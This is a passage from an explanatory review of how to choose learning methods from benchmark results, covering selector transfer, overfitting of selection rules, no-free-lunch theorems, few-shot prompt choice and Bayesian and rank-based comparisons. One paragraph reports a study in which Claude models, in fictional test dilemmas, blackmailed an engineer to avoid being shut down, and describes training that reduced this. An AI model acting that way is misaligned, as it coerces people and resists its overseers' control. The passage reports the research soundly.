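The selectors did not reliably fix this. With six variables, most failed to beat the simple rule on a new suite. The main exception was a selector trained on CEC and tested on the drone problems, which improved the score by up to 0.8. The simple rule must have scored 0.2 or less there, which left room for a large gain. Rescaling the functions before measuring their features, as earlier studies had recommended, cut the gain to between 0.1 and 0.4. More of the transfers worked when the problems had more variables. For example, selectors trained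 on the robot problems beat the simple rule by about 0.1 to 0.2 on problems with 24 and 30 variables. No training suite worked for every target, and a user could not have known in advance which pairs would succeed.

When Cenikj and colleagues trained the selector on a mixture of all four suites, every version of it beat the simple rule. The hidden problems then came from the same mixture, so the selector no longer faced an unfamiliar kind of task. This result supports collecting past tasks as varied as the ones users will bring, but it is weaker evidence about how the selector would perform on a kind of problem that none of the suites contains.

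Earlier work that Cenikj and colleagues review also suggests that a selector does no better than the simple rule when two suites share the same best algorithm and similar patterns of performance. Features are most valuable when the best algorithm changes between suites, but then the selector's training data are least likely to resemble the target.

### Overfitting the selection rule

Choosing the rule with the lowest leave-one-task-out regret out of many can overfit to chance features of the past tasks. An experiment in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this overfitting can be. The study tests AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted a small subset of tasks that would predict an agent's score on the full benchmark, which is expensive to run. They therefore held out one AI model at a time rather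 than one task, but the logic is the same.

A coding agent received the results of six models on 107 tasks. It had to write a procedure that picked 32 tasks and used them to predict a model's score on the full set. The agent could see how well each procedure predicted each of the six models from the other five, and could then revise it. Over 34 candidate procedures, the validation error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00.

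One hidden model cannot show how the procedures would do on new models in general. But the search removed almost all the error on the six models without helping on the seventh, and overfitting is the obvious explanation. For 34 rules fixed in advance and six independent results, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 1.55, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The limit is even weaker for a search that revises each rule after seeing the last error, because M would have to count every rule the search might have produced.

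The subset that Aggarwal and colleagues chose for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, shows a milder sign of the same problem. They settled on their selection method after several rounds of leave-one-model-out testing, and chose 50 tasks because the method ranked the held-out models accurately with 49, 50 and 51. The average error in the predicted scores was 2.16 points with 50 tasks, but 4.36 with 49 and 4.21 with 51. Adding or removing one task should hardly change the error, so the figure for 50 is probably partly luck, and about 4 points is a safer guess for a new model.

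The remedy is to keep the final test outside the search. Researchers can hide one task, run the entire search on the others, including any choice of features and settings, and score the resulting rule on the hidden task. They then repeat the process with a different task hidden. This works only if a computer can redo the whole search from scratch. People cannot forget results they have seen, so if they guide the search themselves, they need to set some tasks aside before they begin and use them only once. With ten tasks, setting aside three leaves seven for choosing a rule and gives a very rough estimate of regret. A team with so few tasks may do better to fix one simple rule in advance, such as the plain average, and apply it to all ten.

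## Choosing a method when no past tasks are available

Cross-validation over past tasks requires results on individual tasks that resemble the target task, and many users do not have them. Some have only the averages from a paper or leaderboard. Others have results on individual tasks, but from a different benchmark or field. Still others have a few labelled examples of the target task, such as 100 e-mails sorted by hand.

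Published averages alone do not guarantee how well a method will do on the new task. A user who has tasks from elsewhere can test a rule for choosing methods on them, but has to assume that the rule will also work on the new task. If labelled examples of the new task are available, the user can compare the methods on it directly, although a small sample often won't show which of two good methods is better.

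### When only averages are available

Suppose method A averages 82% accuracy on a benchmark and method B averages 80%. On one task outside the benchmark, A scores 90% and B scores 70%, while on another the scores are reversed. Both results are compatible with the published averages, since neither task was used to compute them. A user who relies on the averages will choose A for both tasks and score 20 points lower on the second than they would have with B.

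Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. Let p be the probability that a user's rule picks A after seeing the leaderboard. The expected regret is 20(1 − p) points on the target where A is better and 20p points on the target where B is better. These add up to 20, so every rule has an expected regret of at least 10 points on one of the targets. More seeds, more benchmark tasks or the full table of results would not help, because the two targets differ only in results that the table does not contain.

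To get further, the user has to assume some link between the target and the benchmark. If the target is exchangeable with the benchmark tasks, A has the higher expected score, but it may still lose on most tasks, as in the earlier example of three large wins and seven small losses.

A stronger assumption would guarantee a win for A, such as that the difference on the target is within 1.5 points of the average difference. But in the running example, where A leads by 2.0 points on average, six of the ten benchmark tasks would violate that assumption. A user with no other information should still choose A, since nothing in the averages favours B.

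### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this argument from two targets to all possible problems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) covers methods that learn from labelled examples, and *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) covers methods that search for the best value of a function.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state the result precisely for learning. They assume a finite number of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and training examples that do not include every input. A method's error is the chance that it gives the wrong label to an input outside its training set. Every learning method's expected error is exactly 1/2 when averaged uniformly over all possible relations between inputs and labels.

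They illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the training examples show whether six of the kinds are tasty. Method A then predicts that both remaining kinds are tasty, and method B predicts that neither is. The training data leave four possibilities:

| Truth about the two unseen kinds | Errors by A | Errors by B |
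|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Neither tasty | 2 | 0 |

Each method averages one error in two predictions, and so would any other method.

For search, Wolpert and Macready consider all functions f from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. A method evaluates k different inputs, one after another, and obtains a list of values v. For any two methods A and B and any list v,

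Σ P(v | f, k, A) = Σ P(v | f, k, B)

where the sums run over all possible functions f. Any score that depends only on the values found, such as the lowest value so far, therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem does not cover running time.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the learning theorem to comparisons of methods. Each past task becomes a training example, labeled with the method that won. In the running example, A won seven of ten tasks. There are 2,048 possible lists of winners for eleven tasks, and only two match the ten known results, one in which A wins the eleventh task and one in which B does. If all the lists are equally likely, A and B are equally likely to win the eleventh task, despite A's better record.

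The usual reply is that real problems are not spread uniformly over all possible ones. Rao and colleagues made this objection in 1995, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount. Under the uniform distribution, the label of an unseen input is always a fifty-fifty guess, however many examples a method has seen. This assumption makes learning impossible, so all methods do equally well. The earlier benchmark results also conflict with a uniform distribution. In Hardy and colleagues' data, two AI models kept their order from one benchmark to another about 61% of the time, rather than 50%.

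Wolpert agrees that some methods do better in practice, but argues that the fact that problems are not uniformly distributed is not in itself a reason to prefer a particular method, because the real distribution might favour its rival. If one also averages uniformly over all possible distributions of problems, every method again does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging uniformly over distributions needs justification just as averaging uniformly over problems does, and that Wolpert gives none.

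Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that requires no averaging. For any method that learns from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. The two targets in the leaderboard example illustrate this for choosing from averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods also take an explicit assumption as an input, and that theory can show these methods do well relative to that assumption. The guarantee for choosing by average loss over past tasks is similar, since it assumes that the target comes from the same population. The theorems therefore rule out a justification without assumptions, but they are not evidence that methods are equally good on the problems people have in practice.

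### Testing selection rules in new domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested several assumptions about how past data relate to a target. It studied image classifiers that must handle a new *domain*, meaning a new source of images for the same classification problem. For example, a classifier might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of animals and then have to recognize sketches of animals. Each domain corresponds to a task.

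Their test suite, DomainBed, contained nine training algorithms and seven datasets. They hid each domain in turn and tried 20 random settings of each algorithm on the remaining domains. They then compared three ways of choosing among the 20 trained models, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In all they trained 45,900 networks. The last column below is the mean over the nine algorithms:

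| How to choose the settings | Assumption | Accuracy on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back some examples from every training domain and pool them | The target's examples resemble the training examples | 66.5% |
| Leave out one training domain at a time | All domains come from one population | 63.0% |
| Use labelled examples from the target | None about other domains | 68.9% |

Leaving out whole domains did 3.5 points worse than pooling, even though it looks more like the real problem. About three quarters of that gap came from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between images and labels changes from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, the gap averaged about 1 point.

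The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Under each of the three rules, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than 1 point on average. Which algorithm had the highest average also depended on the rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings.

### A rule frozen before its final test

DomainBed compared existing rules. A researcher may instead design a new rule from results on some benchmarks, but then needs to test it on others. Zaveri (2026) did this in stages in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*.

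In an initial experiment, Zaveri compared pooled validation with a score that weighted the average and the worst result on left-out domains equally. The experiment used PACS (a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and a collection of product reviews. With the better of two search procedures, the new score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05).

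Zaveri then developed another rule on two image benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home, which have eight domains between them. For each domain, he trained a network with 64 combinations of settings and looked at how all 64 did on the target. The resulting rule has two steps:

1. Score the 64 combinations by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, leave out one training domain at a time. Choose the combination with the highest average score on the left-out domains after subtracting the standard deviation across them.

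The second step favours settings that do well consistently. Zaveri froze the rule before training anything on the two test benchmarks. TerraIncognita has images from wildlife cameras at four locations, and SVIRO has computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models. On each of these 14 targets, he compared the rule's choice with the choice from pooled validation alone, training each chosen combination with five seeds. Accuracy is the average over classes, in percent:

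| Target | Pooled validation | Frozen rule | Difference (points) | Seeds in which the frozen rule won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 | 30.8 | 30.1 | −0.7 | 3 |
| Location 38 | 20.4 | 23.2 | +2.7 | 5 |
| Location 43 | 23.0 | 23.1 | +0.1 | 3 |
| Location 46 | 22.0 | 21.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| A-Class | 99.0 | 98.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Escape | 98.6 | 98.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Hilux | 96.9 | 97.0 | +0.2 | 4 |
| i3 | 85.9 | 85.8 | −0.1 | 4 |
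| Lexus | 98.2 | 98.1 | −0.1 | 4 |
| Tesla | 97.4 | 96.8 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Tiguan | 84.3 | 85.3 | +1.0 | 3 |
| Tucson | 95.2 | 97.8 | +2.6 | 4 |
| X5 | 93.7 | 89.4 | −4.3 | 1 |
| Zoe | 95.5 | 95.3 | −0.2 | 2 |

The frozen rule won on five targets and lost on nine. On average, it gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. Weighting the two benchmarks equally, as Zaveri had planned, gives an average difference of +0.097 points, with a 95% interval of [−0.685, +0.960]. Weighting the 14 targets equally gives −0.05.

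The interval includes an average gain of nearly 1 point and a loss of 0.7, so the study does not show that the two rules are equally good. The interval also reflects only variation among domains within these two benchmarks, and a third benchmark could give a quite different result. Many of the smaller differences in the table could be seed noise, since a single setting's accuracy typically had a standard deviation between seeds of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

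On all 14 targets, the frozen rule's choice scored better on the left-out training domains than the choice from pooled validation, but it was more accurate on the target in only five cases. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The training domains may not differ from one another in the way they differ from the target. Leaving out a domain also means that the validation models train on less varied data than the final model, such as two locations instead of three on TerraIncognita. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

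After seeing these results, Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule with pooled validation on all four image benchmarks. Only two beat it on average, each by less than 0.1 points. He also chose the rule that did best on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, holding out each benchmark in turn. The chosen rules differed from pooled validation by −1.86, +0.20, +0.21 and −0.25 points, an average loss of 0.43. On this evidence, developing a rule on a few other benchmarks was no better than using pooled validation from the start.

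### Training on cases that resemble the test

A similar problem arises when developers choose training data by its effect on one test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic describe attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Better training examples, which included the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

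The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These matched the largest set of dilemmas on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an audit. The test alone would not have distinguished the two sets. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audits cover a limited range of situations, so doing better on them does not guarantee good behaviour everywhere.

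### How many labelled examples a target test needs

A user who has labelled examples from the target task can run both methods on them, which avoids these assumptions about other tasks. The user still needs to estimate how precise the comparison will be.

Score each example +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The mean of these scores is the difference in accuracy. Let q be the share of examples on which exactly one method is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. The score on one random example has variance q − δ². When the methods are close, δ² is negligible, so with n independent examples the standard error is about

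√(q/n)

If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of examples, the difference in their accuracy measured on 100 examples has a standard error of √(0.10/100) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about ±6.2 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take 0.10 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 960 examples.

| Examples on which exactly one method is right | Standard error with 100 examples (points) | 95% half-width with 100 examples (points) | Examples needed for a half-width of 2 points |
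|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 480 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 960 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 8.8 | 1,920 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 10.7 | 2,880 |

A user who only has to choose a method can manage with less precision. Suppose A alone is right on 6% of examples and B alone on 4%, so A's true accuracy is 2 points higher. B would score higher about one time in four on a test with 100 examples, counting half of the ties as wins for B, and about one time in 40 with 960 examples. Choosing B would lower accuracy by only 2 points, though, and a small test is much better at preventing larger mistakes. If A were better by 10 points and exactly one method were right on 20% of examples, B would score higher on a 100-example test only about 1% of the time.

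These calculations assume that the examples are a random sample of the cases the user will meet and that neither method has learned from them. Some methods also need labelled examples for training, which leaves fewer for testing.

### Choosing with a handful of examples

*Few-shot learning* means learning a task from only a few labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that researchers had often chosen the prompt (the text that presents the task to the model) or the training settings using many additional examples, which a user with only five examples does not have.

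Perez and colleagues tested nine language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had an average of about 12 prompts to choose from and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt by cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example from the other four. They also tried choosing one by having the model predict each example only from the ones before it.

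Both rules did only slightly better than choosing at random. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, cross-validation chose a better prompt than average only about 56% of the time. In 5% of cases, the largest model did about 40 points worse with the chosen prompt than with an average one. The gap to the best prompt is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers seem to have used the same 120 or so test examples both to pick that prompt and to measure its accuracy.

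Increasing the number of examples from five to 40 gave no consistent improvement, at least for the smaller models tested. This fits the calculation above. Even if two prompts differ in correctness on only 10% of examples, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 5 points with 40 examples, and choosing the best of 12 prompts is harder than choosing between two. The models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the losses may have changed, but the sampling error is still the same.

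Perez and colleagues found the same difficulty in choosing training settings. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, averaged 77.2% on eight language tasks with the best of 16 combinations of settings and 73.9% with a random combination. When cross-validation on 32 examples chose the settings, it averaged 73.0%, lower than with a random choice and lower than the published scores of two older methods that ADAPET had appeared to beat. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better than at random would take several thousand examples.

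Few-shot benchmarks usually report an average over many small tasks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) studied how well a user could judge an image classification method on one such task. Their main experiments used tasks with 25 labelled images, five from each of five classes. They estimated the accuracy of five algorithms from those images alone and compared the estimates with the algorithms' accuracy on a much larger test set.

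Cross-validation with five groups of images gave the best estimates, but they were still typically wrong by 9 to 14 points. Leaving out one image at a time sometimes gave estimates below the 20% that random guessing would score. For the algorithm MAML, it estimated accuracy at 15% to 17% when the true averages were between 47% and 70%. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect that the cause is class imbalance, because the left-out image always belongs to the class that now has the fewest training examples.

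A user could still choose well if the estimates put the algorithms in the right order. They rarely did, as the rank correlation with the true order was at most about 0.4. The study also chose an algorithm separately for each task, using four ways of estimating accuracy. Here is how the best of the four compares with using one algorithm throughout:

| Dataset | Algorithm with the best average, used on every task | Best result from choosing for each task | Perfect choice for each task |
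|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 72.1% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
| miniImageNet | 66.1% | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| Meta-Album | 59.4% | 58.6% | 63.5% |

Always choosing the best algorithm for each task would have gained 4 to 8 points over using the one with the best average, although luck on the test images probably inflates this a little. With 25 images, choosing an algorithm for each task gained about 1 point on CIFAR-FS and lost nearly 2 on miniImageNet. The small loss on Meta-Album is within the margin of error. So when the target resembles the benchmark tasks, the benchmark average can be a better guide than a very small sample from the target.

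Small samples also make the methods less stable. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, reviewed 415 papers that mention or study this instability, 254 of which only acknowledge it. They report that a new seed can completely change the ranking of models, and that reordering the examples in a prompt can reduce a model from leading performance to random guessing. A user with few labelled examples therefore faces more seed noise as well as the sampling error calculated above, and extra runs reduce only the seed noise.

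## Estimating the result on the next task

A user who has results for each benchmark task can use them both to choose a method and to estimate how it will do on the next task. The prediction interval from the running example is one such estimate, but it assumes that the true differences follow a normal distribution and that seed noise is equal on every task. Other approaches relax these assumptions or predict something else, such as a method's rank.

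### Which of two methods will be better

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that compares two classifiers on many datasets using their paired differences from cross-validation. They ran ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation on 54 datasets, which gives 100 differences per dataset. The training sets overlap, so the differences on one dataset are correlated. No unbiased estimate of this correlation exists, so they set it to 0.1, one divided by the number of folds. By the design-effect formula, the 100 differences then contain about as much information as nine independent ones.

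The model has two levels:

1. The differences on dataset i vary around a true difference δᵢ, with a standard deviation that belongs to that dataset alone.
2. The true differences vary around a population average δ₀, following a t distribution with scale σ₀ and ν degrees of freedom.

In the earlier notation, δ₀ is d, and σ₀ has the same role as τ. A t distribution with few degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a few extreme datasets have less influence on the estimated average.

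The analysis is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes the values that δ₀, σ₀ and ν might take before anyone sees the results, and combines it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. Corani and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equal if their accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point. To make a prediction for the next dataset, they:

1. draw one set of values for δ₀, σ₀ and ν from the posterior;
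2. use the t distribution with those values to calculate three probabilities for the next dataset: that A is better by more than 1 point, that B is, and that the two are practically equal;
3. note which of the three is largest;
4. repeat this 4,000 times and report how often each outcome came out largest.

The resulting percentages are easy to misread. Corani and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three draws:

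| Draw | First classifier better | Practically equal | Second classifier better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 67% | 28% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of draws in which this was likeliest | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Average probability | 38% | 52% | 10% |

The procedure reports the fourth row, but the chance that the second classifier will be better on the next task is in the last row, which gives 10% instead of zero.

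The gap can be much larger. In the running example, the t distribution used earlier gives a 64% chance that A is truly better by more than 1 point on the next task, a 15% chance that B is, and a 21% chance that they are practically equal. But with τ at 2.56 points, "A better" is the most likely of the three outcomes whenever the population average d is above zero. Counting how often each outcome is the most likely would therefore give A about 98%, the probability that d is above zero. That figure measures certainty about which outcome is most common, and it approaches 100% as the number of tasks grows, even if A loses many of them.

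Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, applied the same procedure to ten pairs of classifiers on the 54 datasets. One pair was naive Bayes, which treats the input variables as independent within each class, and AODE, which relaxes that assumption. The most likely outcome was "AODE better" in 72% of draws, "practically equal" in 28%, and "naive Bayes better" in none.

The results on the 54 individual datasets look less one-sided. AODE was ahead by more than 1 point on 24 datasets, naive Bayes was ahead by that much on three, and they were within a point of each other on 27. AODE's average lead was 1.9 points, but its median lead was 0.7. On a similar dataset, AODE therefore has a little less than an even chance of being clearly better, and otherwise it will probably make little difference. Cross-validation adds some noise to these counts.

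### Tests of average rank

The standard procedure at the time followed 2006 advice from Janez Demšar, who later co-authored both Bayesian papers. For comparing two classifiers, he recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the paired differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the sum of the ranks for the positive differences with the sum for the negative ones. In the running example, the sums are 46.5 and 8.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. For naive Bayes and AODE, the p-value is about one in a million.

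For more than two classifiers, Demšar favoured the Friedman test with a correction by Nemenyi, as Szymański and Gorman (2020) recount in *Is the Best Better?*. The Friedman test ranks all k methods on each of N datasets and checks whether their average ranks differ more than they would if every order were equally likely. Under Nemenyi's correction, two methods then differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

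q√(k(k + 1) / (6N))

apart, where q is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. With 54 datasets, this threshold is 0.83 ranks. With 540 it would be 0.26, so much smaller differences in average rank would become significant, while the methods' ranks would vary just as much from one dataset to the next. Neither test gives a probability for the next dataset.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Corani and colleagues compared J48, a program that builds decision trees, with a "grafted" version of it. The grafted version was significantly better on the signed-rank test (p < 0.01) because it was ahead on most datasets. But its lead was usually less than a point, and "practically equal" was the most likely outcome in every Bayesian draw.

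The same contrast appeared when Corani and colleagues simulated two classifiers with a typical true difference of half a point. The signed-rank test found a significant difference in about a quarter of experiments with 50 datasets. The Bayesian model never assigned more than 95% probability to either classifier being better, and in about 40% of experiments it assigned more than 95% to the two being practically equal. But it was less likely than the signed-rank test to detect true differences slightly larger than 1 point.

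### Where the Bayesian model can fail

Corani and colleagues also tested the model on artificial data for which they knew the true differences. They compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with a decision tree in 54 settings that varied the sample size, the noise and the number of irrelevant variables. LDA was better by more than a point in 65% of the settings. They repeatedly gave the model results from 36 of the settings, and it assigned LDA a probability above 95% in 27.5% of the repetitions. In another 44%, LDA's probability was at least three times that of either other outcome. In 2%, practical equality wrongly had a lead of that size. The model therefore usually favored the correct outcome, although the true differences did not follow a t distribution.

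It also improves the estimates for individual datasets by moving each one toward the overall average. The weight on a dataset's own result is roughly the fraction of the variation that is real. In the running example, that is 6.53/(6.53 + 0.8) = 0.89, so A's lead on task 1 shrinks from 6 points to about 5.6. In one set of simulations, this adjustment cut the typical error from 1.9 points to 1.3 with five datasets and to 1.1 with 50.

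Two reasonable priors for ν gave probabilities of 87% and 95% that a variant of naive Bayes is better than J48, so a researcher using a 95% threshold might draw different conclusions depending on the prior.

The model is least trustworthy with very few datasets. Szymański and Gorman applied it to six programs that label words by part of speech, using only two collections of text. They estimated a probability of about 80% that Flair, then the newest program, was more accurate than its closest rival. Two datasets contain almost no information about how much a difference varies between datasets, so this estimate must depend heavily on the prior. Both collections also consist of American financial news. Szymański and Gorman point out that the estimates are valid only if the datasets are a representative sample of a coherent population, so they would not apply to someone working with medical notes,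 for instance.

They set the limits for practical equality to match the 95% confidence intervals in an earlier study of the same programs, so that they could compare the two sets of results. For word-level accuracy, the limits were about 0.2 points. In general, they recommend instead basing the limits on how much human annotators disagree, or on how much error a later use of the labels can tolerate.

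### Where a method will rank

A leaderboard user may want to know where a method will rank among many competitors. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate a range for a method's rank on a new task. They need results for all M methods on all N tasks, with several scores per method on each task, such as one for each question or each cross-validation fold. With rank 1 as the best, their procedure is:

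1. On each task, compare every pair of methods with paired t-tests, correcting for the number of rivals.
2. For each method, count the rivals that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse. Its rank interval on that task runs from 1 plus the first count to M minus the second.
3. Take one method's intervals from all N tasks, and sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately.
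4. Report the range from the k-th smallest lower end to the k-th largest upper end, where k is (N + 1)α₂/2, rounded down.

For example, if one of five methods significantly beats two rivals and significantly loses to one, its rank interval on that task is 2 to 3.

The theorem assumes that the benchmark tasks and the new task are independent draws from one population. It also assumes that each interval from step 2 contains the method's true rank with probability at least 1 − α₁. The final interval then contains the method's true rank on the new task with probability at least

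1 − α₁ − α₂

This follows from considering the interval that steps 1 and 2 would give for the new task. That interval would miss the true rank with probability at most α₁. Its lower end is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all N + 1 lower ends, so the chance that it lies below the k-th smallest of the other N is at most k/(N + 1), which is no more than α₂/2. The same bound holds for the upper end, so the three chances add up to at most α₁ + α₂. No assumption about how ranks vary between tasks is necessary.

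The procedure needs enough tasks to give a useful interval. If k is zero, the final interval includes every rank from 1 to M. For k to be at least 1, α₂ must be at least 2/(N + 1). If a user wants 95% coverage and allows 1% for errors within tasks, α₂ is 0.04. N + 1 must then be at least 50, so the benchmark needs at least 49 tasks.

| Tasks | Smallest possible α₂ | Highest guarantee with α₁ = 1% |
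|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 49 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| 199 | 1.0% | 98.0% |

With exactly 49 tasks, the interval runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end in the benchmark. The same reasoning applies to paired differences. In the running example, if the ten benchmark tasks and the next task are exchangeable, the difference measured on the next task with five seeds will lie between −2 and +6 with a probability of at least 9/11, or about 82%. Ten tasks were enough for the 95% interval of [−4.4, 8.4] only because that interval assumed a normal distribution.

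### Ranks on TabArena

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the procedure to TabArena, a benchmark for data in tables, with 44 models and 51 datasets. They set α₁ to 5% and α₂ to 50%, so the theorem guarantees only 45% coverage. This makes k equal to 13, and each interval covers roughly the middle half of a model's results. The 51 datasets would have been just enough to guarantee 95% coverage, but each interval would then have stretched to the most extreme ends.

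The rank intervals still showed that every version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from the most similar past examples, was consistently among the worst models. This was not clear from the leaderboard's Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, which placed one version above five other models.

Two of the strongest models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical intervals for their rank on the next dataset, but for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets. RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others, and it was more precise on regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that RealMLP would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression dataset. The widths of the intervals alone do not support this, because a narrow interval can surround a bad rank.

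They checked coverage on MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects. They used 47 subjects to calculate intervals for 15 models, then measured coverage on the other ten. Average coverage was at least 45% for every model, as the theorem requires, although ten subjects provide only a rough check.

In simulations, the intervals were wider than necessary. With α₂ at 50% and no ties or correlations between models, they contained the true rank on 73% to 82% of new tasks when each method had 200 scores per task. With ten scores per task, coverage rose to 98% or 99%, because noise makes the intervals from individual tasks wide. Going from 20 tasks to 60 narrowed the final intervals by an average of only about 1% of the full range of ranks.

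However, the task-level intervals on TabArena may be too narrow because their t-tests treat cross-validation folds as independent. The folds' training sets overlap, and Benavoli and colleagues warn that this makes such tests find false differences much more often than they should.

The guarantee also applies to each method separately. It covers a user who decides on CatBoost in advance and then asks how it will rank, but not one who picks the most attractive of all 44 intervals, since that interval may look good partly by chance. A rank also doesn't show whether first and tenth place differ by 0.1 points or by 10.

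### Whether a second study would agree

Researchers planning a benchmark may care less about a single new task than about whether another team would get similar results on other tasks. Matteucci and colleagues define the *generalizability* of a study as the probability that two independent studies of the same size produce results within a chosen distance of each other. Each study draws n tasks from the same population and ranks the methods on every task, so the comparison is between two sets of n rankings.

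The distance depends on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two rankings are. Matteucci and colleagues use different kernels for different research questions:

- The Borda kernel looks only at how many methods a chosen method equals or beats. It suits the question of whether that method keeps its position.
- The Jaccard kernel compares the groups of top methods, dividing the number that appear in both groups by the number that appear in either. It suits the question of whether the same methods are always best.
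- The Mallows kernel counts the pairs of methods that appear in a different order. It suits the question of whether the whole ranking stays the same.

Suppose three language models try to find a checkmate in one move in each of two chess positions. All three tie on one position, and only the first model succeeds on the other. The first model does at least as well as the others both times, so its Borda similarity is 1. The top group shrinks from three models to one, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/3. The Mallows similarity is 0.72. The same results can therefore be highly repeatable for one question and not for another.

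The distance between the two studies is their *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Its square is the average similarity within the first study plus the average within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two studies contain the same rankings in the same proportions, these terms cancel and the distance is zero.

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, use the same kind of definition for other results besides rankings. They call the probability *kernel external validity*:

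Eₙ(P, ε) = Pr(MMD between two studies of size n ≤ ε)

Here P is the distribution of results over the population, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as agreement. ε is set from a tolerance δ that is easier to interpret, such as the share of pairs of methods ranked in a different order. When the number of tasks n is large, the distance within which two studies agree with a given probability provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving ε requires about four times as many tasks. Researchers can then run a small study, repeatedly draw pairs of smaller studies from its results, and extrapolate to the size they need.

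### The study sizes required

Matteucci and colleagues estimated the required size for two existing studies. One compared 32 ways of encoding categories, such as colours or job titles, as numbers that a classifier can use. The other was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The question in each case below is whether the same methods are always best, with a 95% probability of agreement and δ = 0.05:

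| Case | Size required | Size of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders used with LightGBM, without tuning | 28 datasets | 30 |
| Encoders used with logistic regression, fully tuned | 47 datasets | 30 |
| Language models translating invented languages, with no examples | 65 subtasks | 10 |
| Language models doing arithmetic, with two examples | 1 subtask | 21 |

The same version of Google's PaLM model was best on all 21 arithmetic subtasks, so the arithmetic case needed only one. But nobody could have known that from a single subtask. In tests with artificial rankings, about 20 preliminary runs usually gave an estimate between half and twice the true size.

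With a looser tolerance of δ = 0.1, Matteucci and Neumann found that about 15 datasets were enough to answer the same question about encoders in the median configuration. They also simulated a study that adds ten datasets at a time until it has enough. Its goal was to test whether the whole ranking of encoders stays the same when the classifier is a decision tree, with δ = 0.05. The study stopped at 20 datasets, when an estimated 13 were needed, and the estimate settled at 12 as more datasets were added.

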